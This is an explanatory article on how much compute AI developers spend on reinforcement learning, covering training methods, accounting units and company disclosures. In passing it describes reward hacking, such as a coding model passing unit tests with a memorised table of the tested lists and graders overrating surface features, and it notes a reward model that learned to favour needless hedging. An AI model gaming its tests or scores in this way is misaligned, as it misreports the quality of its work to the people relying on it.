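# Reinforcement-learning compute at AI developers, and whether heavy spending signals overoptimisation

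## How reinforcement learning fits into training a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of language-model training in which the model attempts a task, each attempt is scored, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For years AI developers used only a small fraction of their computing power for this stage. Some now use as much for RL as for the training that comes before it. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, an announcement from the programming-tool company Cursor, post-training its coding model (all the training after the first, general stage) took more compute than pretraining the base model. Some observers see this much RL compute as a warning sign of overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a rising score still means a better result. Whether they are right depends on what RL changes in a model and on what the score measures.

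### The stages of training

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Pretraining sets these parameters by running the model through a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting them slightly at each position so that the actual next token becomes more probable. Most of the model's knowledge, such as facts and programming languages, comes from this stage, but a habit of answering questions does not. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later work, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. When they asked GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, why it is important to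 eat socks after meditating, it continued with more questions and answers about enlightenment and smelly feet.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training method as pretraining but on different text. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on predicting those answers token by token. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors, producing a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining. SFT mainly changes how the model responds, so that it treats a question as something to answer. SFT is limited because it teaches imitation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that human examples cap the performance of a model that learns to reason from them.

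In RL, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for them, with no example answer to copy. Training can therefore strengthen solutions that no person wrote down, but only ones the model already finds occasionally, so RL depends heavily on the stages before it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. At small budgets, the best split gave most of the compute to pretraining, because extra RL could not make up for a weaker pretrained model. The best share for RL grew with the budget.

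Developers do not always run the stages in this order. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL straight after pretraining, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on a few thousand conversational examples, ran RL, returned to SFT with a wider set of material, and finished with a second round of RL.

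### One step on a coding problem

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. In RL, the environment consists of the task, any tools the model may use, and the program that scores the result. Here the scorer runs unit tests, each of which calls the function on a known list and compares the output with the correct median. The function scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

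The model makes four complete attempts, or rollouts. Because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the attempts differ. Three of them return one middle element and ignore the fact that a list of even length has two, so they fail. The fourth averages the two and passes. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the group's average is 0.25. The training algorithm then works out an advantage for each rollout:

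advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the passing rollout and lowers the probability of the tokens in the failing ones, in proportion to these advantages. After the update, the model will average the two middle elements a little more often on this problem and similar ones.

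This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will go, then compares the actual score with that prediction. GRPO compares the score with the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second model. The example shows the published method, which may not match what any one company runs. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) expected the large labs to stay with their own variants of PPO.

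Each rollout's score counts only relative to the others in its group, so if every rollout passes or every rollout fails, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *OR Else* (2026) lists the diversity of rewards within the group as one of the factors that determine how informative the estimate is. Uninformative groups take just as much compute to generate, so a developer who sets problems that are far too hard or far too easy can use a lot of compute without changing the model.

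Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If the passing function had worked only because it contained a table of the exact lists in the tests, each token of that table would get the same +1.73.

Another rule, clipping, limits how much any one batch of rollouts can change the model. For each token, the algorithm tracks the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated the rollout. Once an update moves that ratio outside a set range, the token stops contributing to further changes in the same direction. DeepSeek found that too narrow a range hurt performance and too wide a range risked instability.

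Real runs repeat the step thousands of times. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout was initially limited to 32,768 tokens, and the limit later doubled. Patel and AJ call RL heavy on inference (running a model, as opposed to changing it) because it involves so much generation. Rollouts can be longer still for agents, which are models that work with tools over many turns. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a chart from one of Microsoft AI's production runs in which the median software-engineering rollout lasts 93 minutes.

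### Where the score comes from

The score used in training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developer wants. It may come from a model of human preferences or from a mechanical check, but neither measures exactly what the developer wants.

A reward model is a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer. To build theirs, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, 36 of them for nine answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person will choose the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%.

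That number is only a rough measure of how good an answer is. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had a single judge. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the other contractors' choices about 70% of the time. What contractors prefer can also differ from what serves users. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT, the finished model, replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to tell. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to prefer hedging because they had told contractors to reward humility.

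A verifiable reward comes from a rule or a test. For R1-Zero, a program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct answer, or ran the model's code against test cases. A format reward of equal weight checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek kept reward models out of this training because it had seen them suffer from reward hacking in large-scale RL. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have required more compute.

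On a well-posed problem, a verifiable reward is much closer to the truth than a reward model's estimate, but a matching number does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound, and DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning. Unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write. In the median example, the table of tested lists earns full marks but does not work for any other list. Patel and AJ observe that heavy use of unit tests steers a model towards passing tests and away from writing good code.

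Many tasks that developers care about, such as writing or giving medical advice, cannot be scored by running a test. Instead, a second language model can grade each rollout against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Lambert reports that current environments rely heavily on such graders. As with reward models, a rollout can earn a high score by including features that the grader overrates.

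A single run often adds several rewards together. In R1's second round of RL, DeepSeek combined rule-based checks and reward models with a bonus for keeping the reasoning in one language. The language bonus slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier for people to read.

### The KL penalty

Many RL recipes penalise the model for moving away from where it started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance measures how far its output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, equal to a coefficient, β, times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability. If RL has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β at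 0.04 the penalty is about 0.06. These penalties add up over a long answer, so a large departure must bring a large reward to offset them. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation of the reward model, which learned mostly from the pre-RL model's answers and has less data on answers very different from those. Recent recipes have weakened or dropped the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* at 0.001, and for R1 DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference moved along with the model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a recipe for mathematical reasoning with a rule-based checker, leaves the penalty out, plausibly because a rule does not become less accurate as the model changes. If the rule is faulty, however, a weaker penalty leaves the model freer to exploit the fault.

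### From finishing stage to main use of compute

In 2022, RL used a small share of training compute. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) on RL for their largest InstructGPT model, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The effect was still large. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The proportions changed little for two years. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training.

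RL's role changed with o1, which OpenAI released in an early version on 12 September 2024. Before answering, the model writes out a long chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, which OpenAI trained using RL. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that performance kept improving with more RL compute. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

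Verifiable rewards help explain why developers can now run RL for so long. DeepSeek ran R1's second round of RL for 1,700 steps but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because it found that using them for more steps may lead to reward hacking. It trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with rule-based rewards alone.

Spending on RL rose later. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts without reasoning training. On some mathematics and science benchmarks, the gain was about as large as that from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although part of it came from thinking longer when answering. In June 2025 Patel and AJ still described the labs' spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI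 built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of the company's progress came from post-training and more RL compute. In November 2026 Lambert cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training and RL take more than half of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The training recipe has also become harder to infer from a single model. Lambert describes a pattern from 2026 in which a developer trains several specialist models, each with RL in its own domain, and then trains one final model to match them all. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra are among the models trained this way. Much of the RL compute behind such a model went into training the specialists.

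## How reinforcement-learning compute is counted

Claims about heavy RL spending usually rest on the RL share, which is RL compute divided by pretraining compute. This share depends heavily on the unit used to measure compute. The Allen Institute for AI publishes detailed training records for its model Olmo 3 Think 32B. RL compute was about 9% of pretraining compute when measured in hours of chip time, but only about 0.5% when measured in arithmetic operations.

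### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers usually estimate training compute with a rule of thumb. A model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, which makes 2 FLOP. Learning from the token takes about 4 more per parameter, because it also requires calculating how each parameter should change. Pretraining therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In RL, the model first generates the token, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and then trains on it, which takes about 6 more, for a total of about 8.

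If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion FLOP, or roughly 3e24 (a 3 followed by 24 zeros).

A GPU-hour is one chip (a graphics processing unit) in use for one hour, however much or little it computes. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 1e15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers. Real workloads fall well short of this peak, and the fraction they reach is the utilisation:

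FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Multiplying GPU-hours by an hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars. Many estimates use $2 an hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, allows for a range of $1.50 to $3.00. If a developer uses the same chips at the same price for both stages, RL's share is the same in dollars as in GPU-hours. The two shares differ when prices or chips differ, or when the dollar figure includes costs other than chip time.

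### Why an hour of RL contains fewer FLOP

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each parameter it fetches from memory for all of them. Generation is slower because the model must choose each token before it can start on the next. For every new token, the chip must fetch the parameters again, along with stored data about the text so far, and it does little arithmetic with them. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory speed is the main limit on how fast a model generates rollouts.

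Generating many rollouts at once helps because one fetch serves all of them, but the rollouts finish at different times. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports a case in which a few long answers left the chip working on very small batches for more than half of the generation time. Chips also sit idle when a rollout waits for a result from an outside tool.

Developers often assign some chips to generate rollouts and others to train the model on them. The training chips also spend time waiting. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured each stage of Olmo 3's training and found that the training chips spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts, even though the two groups worked in parallel.

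The share of each training step spent on generation depends on the task. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time. In their own tests it took 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer chains of thought.

For Olmo 3, the RL share depends heavily on whether compute is counted in GPU-hours or FLOP. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took 1,050,287 GPU-hours. RL for the reasoning version took 68,500 GPU-hours on the generating chips and 27,400 on the training chips, or 9.1% of pretraining in total. For the FLOP count, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, which comes to about 1.1e24 FLOP. The RL trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP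 per parameter per token, that is about 4.8e21 FLOP, or 0.45% of pretraining.

This rough calculation ignores the extra arithmetic that long texts require, and the generating chips may have produced rollouts that the trainer never used. But even if they generated three times as many tokens, the share would stay below 1%. On these figures, a GPU-hour of RL involved about a twentieth as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining. xAI's claim that RL matched pretraining for Grok 4 could therefore be true in GPU-hours but far from true in FLOP.

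FLOP are a better unit than GPU-hours for judging overoptimisation, because GPU-hours include time when chips are waiting, which does not change the model. Ettinger and colleagues made their RL training about four times faster, largely through better engineering. Such a speed-up cuts RL's share of GPU-hours without reducing the optimisation pressure on the model. FLOP are still an imperfect guide, since they include compute used on groups of rollouts that all pass or all fail, from which the model learns nothing.

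### Estimating RL compute from partial disclosures

Few developers publish enough for a calculation like the one for Olmo, so outsiders work from whatever they can find. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI started from the number of rollouts. Microsoft had disclosed an RL run of 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI assumed an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout:

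90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

460 million tokens × 14 billion parameters × 6 FLOP ≈ 4e19 FLOP

That is less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. The method requires no assumption about utilisation, but it depends on the average rollout length, which Epoch AI estimated by eye from a chart. The factor of 6 leaves out the compute used to generate the tokens. Using 8 to include it gives about 5e19 FLOP, which is still a tiny share of pretraining compute.

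For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Epoch AI had a number of GPU-hours instead. Nvidia had reported 140,000 H100-hours for RL, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

140,000 × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5e23 FLOP

Nvidia built the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4e25 FLOP to train, so the RL share is about 0.4%. This estimate assumes 30% GPU utilisation, a typical figure for large-scale training that Epoch AI warned might not hold for RL. Denain and Wu later assumed 5–20% for RL in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Across those ranges, the 140,000 GPU-hours could amount to between 5e21 and 1e23 FLOP.

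Nvidia had also fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron, with supervised learning, on text from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had done the same for Phi-4-reasoning with text from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models learned partly from the results of RL at other companies, but their RL shares don't include that compute, so a low share does not mean that RL had little influence on a model's behaviour.

### DeepSeek's R1

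Estimates for DeepSeek's R1 work range from a fraction of a percent to about 20%. The 20% comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which appeared before DeepSeek had published its costs. It covers R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained with RL alone. From DeepSeek's charts, Epoch AI inferred about 8,000 training steps and an average rollout of about 4,000 tokens. It did not know how many rollouts each step used, so it borrowed the numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics, which used 1,024 problems per step and 64 rollouts per problem:

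8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6e23 FLOP

Pretraining took about 3e24 FLOP, which gives the 20%. Epoch AI described the borrowed batch size as the largest source of uncertainty.

DeepSeek later published its own figures in *DeepSeek-R1*. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. R1 took another 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek put the total cost at $294,000, of which R1-Zero accounted for $202,000.

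The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 H800 GPU-hours for pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study of how RL results improve with compute, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put R1-Zero's RL compute at 3.75% of pretraining compute. They rounded the RL run to 100,000 GPU-hours and divided by the pretraining hours.

The 20% figure is too high, so units explain only part of the gap between it and 3.75%. Even at full 16-bit speed, 101,000 H800-hours could deliver only about 3.6e23 FLOP, well short of 6e23. The error came mainly from the borrowed batch size. DeepSeek's real batches were 128 times smaller, so its run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, not the 524 million that Epoch AI's estimate implied.

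With the published batch size and the same 4,000 tokens per rollout, R1-Zero's RL comes to about 6e21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because the model's answers became much longer after DeepSeek raised the length limit at step 8,200.

| What the figure counts | RL | Pretraining | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero in FLOP, with the batch size that Epoch AI borrowed | 6e23 | 3e24 | 20% |
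| R1-Zero in FLOP, with DeepSeek's published batch size and 4,000 tokens per rollout | 6e21 | 3e24 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero in H800-hours | 101,000 | 2,664,000 | 3.8% |
| R1-Zero, fine-tuning data and R1 in H800-hours | 147,000 | 2,664,000 | 5.5% |

Epoch AI's cost estimate for R1-Zero, about $1 million, was more accurate than its FLOP estimate because two errors partly cancelled out. If rollouts did average 4,000 tokens, the FLOP estimate was about 100 times too high. But Epoch AI also assumed that RL used the chips about as fully as pretraining, which made each FLOP look about 20 times cheaper than it was, so the cost estimate was only about five times too high. Epoch AI considered whether utilisation might be five times worse in RL than in pretraining and judged that unrealistic. DeepSeek's figures suggest that the drop was even larger.

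The percentage also depends on which model is being measured. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model rather than from R1-Zero, which it used to help write training examples. R1 itself therefore received at most 41,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 1.5% of pretraining. The 5.5% figure covers the whole project, so it overstates how much RL went into R1 itself.

### The final run and the work around it

Besides the final run, which produces the released model, developers pay for failed runs, experiments with different settings and models they never release. Published figures often leave these out. DeepSeek states that its $5.576 million cost figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments. Its GPU-hour figure for R1 covers only H800 chips, so it leaves out earlier experiments with a smaller model on older A100s.

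Morrison and colleagues counted both development and final runs for the whole Olmo 3 family. Development took 82.2% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours. It made up about 92% of RL compute and 68.5% of pretraining compute, so including it considerably raises RL compute relative to pretraining. In the final runs, RL used 115,000 GPU-hours, or 9% of the 1.28 million used for pretraining. With development included, RL used 1.41 million, or 35% of the 4.07 million used for pretraining.

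The higher figure is more useful for questions about budgets. It is a weaker measure of how heavily RL optimised a released model, because most of those hours went into models that the developer discarded. The discarded models still matter somewhat, because a developer who trains many versions and keeps the one with the best benchmark score is also optimising for that benchmark.

Counting the time a cluster is reserved gives different results again. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B occupied a cluster of 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour. Pretraining and the later stages of base-model training took about 47 days, including crashes and restarts. Post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings, took about 9 days, or 19% as long. Those 9 days covered supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning as well as reinforcement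 learning.

A developer who starts from somebody else's model can report a very high RL share of compute. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to improve reasoning in Cantonese, the main RL stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, while all of the project's other training took 327. RL took five to eight times as many GPU-hours as the rest, but the 327 hours exclude the original pretraining of the models the project built on.

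Synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for training, is also hard to classify. Generating it for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues list those hours separately because the AMD chips do a different amount of work per hour than the other chips used. Some of the time went into testing RL problems and discarding those the model solved too easily. One developer might count this filtering as RL and another as data preparation.

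Environments raise a similar problem. A second model used as a grader takes GPU time, but unit tests can run on ordinary processors, which GPU-hours do not cover. Developers also buy environments from suppliers or pay staff to build them. A dollar figure includes those costs only if the developer adds them, and a FLOP count never includes them.

Company accounts show how small a part of the total the final runs can be. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with all spending on compute for research and development:

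| Company | Research and development compute | Part spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The total spending for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, comes from documents the companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs themselves, mostly from FLOP, so those figures depend on their assumptions about utilisation and prices. MiniMax's percentage is especially uncertain because it includes a video model, Hailuo 02, that may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the percentage falls to 12.2%.

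The percentages are shares of dollars spent. Chips tend to do less arithmetic per hour during experiments than in final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars. Morrison and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference in utilisation, but lower utilisation in experiments means each dollar spent on them buys fewer FLOP. The percentages also do not separate RL from pretraining, so they cannot show how much any of the three companies spent on RL.

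### What a stated RL share must specify

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, sets a useful example. Next to its GPU-hours, including 763 for the released RL run, it lists what the numbers leave out, such as tests, discarded runs and retries. To compare two developers' RL shares, a reader needs to know:

- whether the share is in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars, and what utilisation, chips and prices any conversion assumes;
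- which work counts as RL, including generation, updates, graders and the filtering of problems;
- whether the RL compute covers only the released model or also other models that helped to train it;
- whose pretraining the share uses for comparison, and whether that includes later stages of base-model training;
- whether the figures cover only final runs or also failed runs and experiments;
- whether a dollar figure includes synthetic data and environments.

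## What developers have disclosed about their spending

Few AI developers publish RL budgets as detailed as those for DeepSeek's R1 or Olmo 3. More often, a company gives a single ratio at a product launch without saying whether it is based on FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. The developer's own statements deserve the most weight, even though companies have a motive to advertise the effort behind a new product. Outsiders' readings of a developer's chart depend on how they interpret the axes, and analysts' estimates use sources and assumptions that readers usually cannot check.

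### OpenAI

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, is usually said to have used ten times the RL compute of o1. The figure comes from a chart in OpenAI's launch video that plots scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis covered, but Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that it almost certainly covered RL alone. The chart begins with an early version of o1 that had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. If the axis measured total compute, that version would have had almost no pretraining and could hardly have solved competition problems.

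Epoch AI's reading is persuasive, but it gives only a ratio. OpenAI has not published o1's RL compute, so a tenfold increase could have taken RL from 0.1% of pretraining to 1%, or from 5% to 50%. Epoch AI also did not know how OpenAI had measured the compute. Its best guess was that RL for o1, and probably for o3, still used less compute than the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 1e26 FLOP.

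In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on RL. No RL figure for the GPT-6 series appears to be public.

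### xAI

xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, a 200,000-GPU cluster, with more than ten times the compute used before. According to The Information, xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. In the launch video, the presenters instead claimed ten times as much RL compute as "any of the models out there", according to a rough machine transcript of the podcast episode *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!*. The comparison with Grok 3 is more reliable because xAI could measure the compute used for its own earlier model but could only guess at its rivals'.

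xAI also reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times more compute-efficient. If that gain applied to the whole RL run and came on top of the tenfold increase, Grok 4 received the equivalent of about sixty times Grok 3's RL. xAI did not say whether the two numbers multiply.

The opening slide of the launch presentation suggested that RL for Grok 4 took as much compute as pretraining. Observers disagreed about what this meant. They put pretraining at about 3e26 FLOP, which is roughly what 100,000 H100s can do in three months at 40% utilisation:

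100,000 × 2,160 hours × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.4 ≈ 3e26 FLOP

Read literally, xAI's comparison of RL with pretraining implies that RL for Grok 4 took another 3e26 FLOP. Others argued that xAI was almost certainly comparing chip time, and they used its prices to estimate how much less arithmetic a chip does per hour in RL. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens for Grok 4 and $15 per million output tokens. Processing input uses a chip about as fully as pretraining does, while generating output is closer to RL. If prices follow the cost of chip time, a chip does about a fifth as much arithmetic in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining, and RL for Grok 4 took about 6e25 FLOP.

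Prices also reflect profit margins and competition, so the factor of five is rough. Using the ratio of about one twentieth measured for Olmo 3 would lower the figure to 1.5e25. The chip-time reading is more plausible because generation is so slow, but xAI's phrase "at pretraining scale" fits either reading.

The slide also showed the same amount of pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4. If Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and ten times as much for RL as Grok 3, then Grok 3's RL compute was already about a tenth of its pretraining compute.

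xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. xAI describes training across tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, with RL on hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering and other technical work. Converting the number of tasks into compute would require the number of rollouts per task, their average length and the size of the model. No RL share for Grok 4.5 appears to be public.

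### DeepSeek

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reports that its post-training budget exceeded 10% of pretraining cost. The company argues that developers of open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because they invested too little in post-training.

DeepSeek reports V3.2's post-training compute as a percentage of pretraining cost and does not give GPU-hours. If pretraining cost means the 2,664,000 H800-hours it reported for the original V3, post-training took at least 10% of that, or about 266,000 hours, which would cost about $530,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 1.8 times the 147,000 hours of the whole R1 project. The total would be higher if DeepSeek also counted the later training that turned V3 into V3.2's base. Part of that training adapted the model to a method of handling long texts that needs less compute. That part used 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as the original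 pretraining.

Post-training also includes more than RL. DeepSeek trained a specialist model with large-scale RL for each of several domains, including mathematics, programming and web search. It used the specialists to generate training data for the final model, which it then trained with thousands of further steps of RL. The 10% figure probably includes the specialists, in which case the final model itself received less RL than the percentage suggests. No comparable percentage for DeepSeek V4 appears to be public.

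### Cursor

Cursor has published more ratios than any other company here, and its figures are the highest. It built Composer 1.5, released in early 2026, by scaling RL "20x further" than for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model. Cursor says post-training used more compute than pretraining that model did. If nearly all the post-training was RL, then Composer 1's RL, a twentieth as much, used at least 5% of the pretraining compute. Cursor did not name the base model or the unit in its announcement, so the ratio cannot be converted to FLOP, and if the base model was small, even a modest amount of RL could exceed its pretraining compute.

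For Composer 2, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and added a stage of continued pretraining before RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model on a large body of text, mostly code, and then running large-scale RL. Continued pretraining uses the same next-token objective as ordinary pretraining, which makes the later figures harder to interpret.

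The often-quoted 85% figure for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, comes from Cursor's product page, *Composer*. A chart there divides the model's compute among Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own work, with a caption attributing 85% to "additional training and RL". The figure therefore covers continued pretraining as well as RL.

The RL share could vary widely depending on how Cursor divided its 85 percentage points between continued pretraining and RL. If continued pretraining took 25 points, RL would account for 60, which is four times Moonshot's 15 but only one and a half times the total pretraining of 40. If continued pretraining took 60 points, RL would account for 25, a third of the total pretraining of 75.

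The outside researcher elie (2026), in *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, estimated that Cursor's compute budget could have pretrained a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 6.7e25 FLOP. The estimate fits poorly with the 85% figure if both count FLOP. The remaining 15% would be about 1e25 FLOP, and to use that much on Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, Moonshot would have had to train on more than 50 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Either the estimate is too high, or one of the two figures measures chip time.

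A compute figure published at launch can also become outdated, because training may continue after release. Cursor describes a method it calls real-time RL, in which it uses real users' reactions as a reward and releases an improved version of the model several times a day.

Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. That model is probably Grok 4.5, which Cursor described in July 2026 as its first model trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor said Grok 4.5 was built on a new pretrained model and trained with RL on problems that even frontier models fail to solve. The tenfold increase covers pretraining and RL together, and because the new model needed its own pretraining, RL may well account for a smaller share of its compute than of Composer 2.5's.

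### Anthropic

Anthropic does not appear to have published an RL share for any Claude model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2025 essay, quoted by Epoch AI, that RL spending was "small for all players" and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for R1 falls within that range. Amodei added that companies were working quickly to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He was presumably guessing about other companies, though he knew Anthropic's own budget.

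Anthropic gave a more specific figure on 4 December 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He acknowledged that the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. The LessWrong user backslashN relays a clarification that the figure includes RL compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

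This sets an upper limit on RL compute for most of the year's Claude models, but it doesn't show how much of the total was RL. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" is consistent with Claude Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having taken more total compute.

Spending on RL could still be very large below that ceiling. If RL made up half of a 1e26 FLOP budget, it would take 70 million to 280 million GPU-hours on H100s at the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed for RL. At $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million to $560 million. Amodei's prediction of RL budgets in the hundreds of millions of dollars could therefore have come true without any of these models passing 1e26 FLOP.

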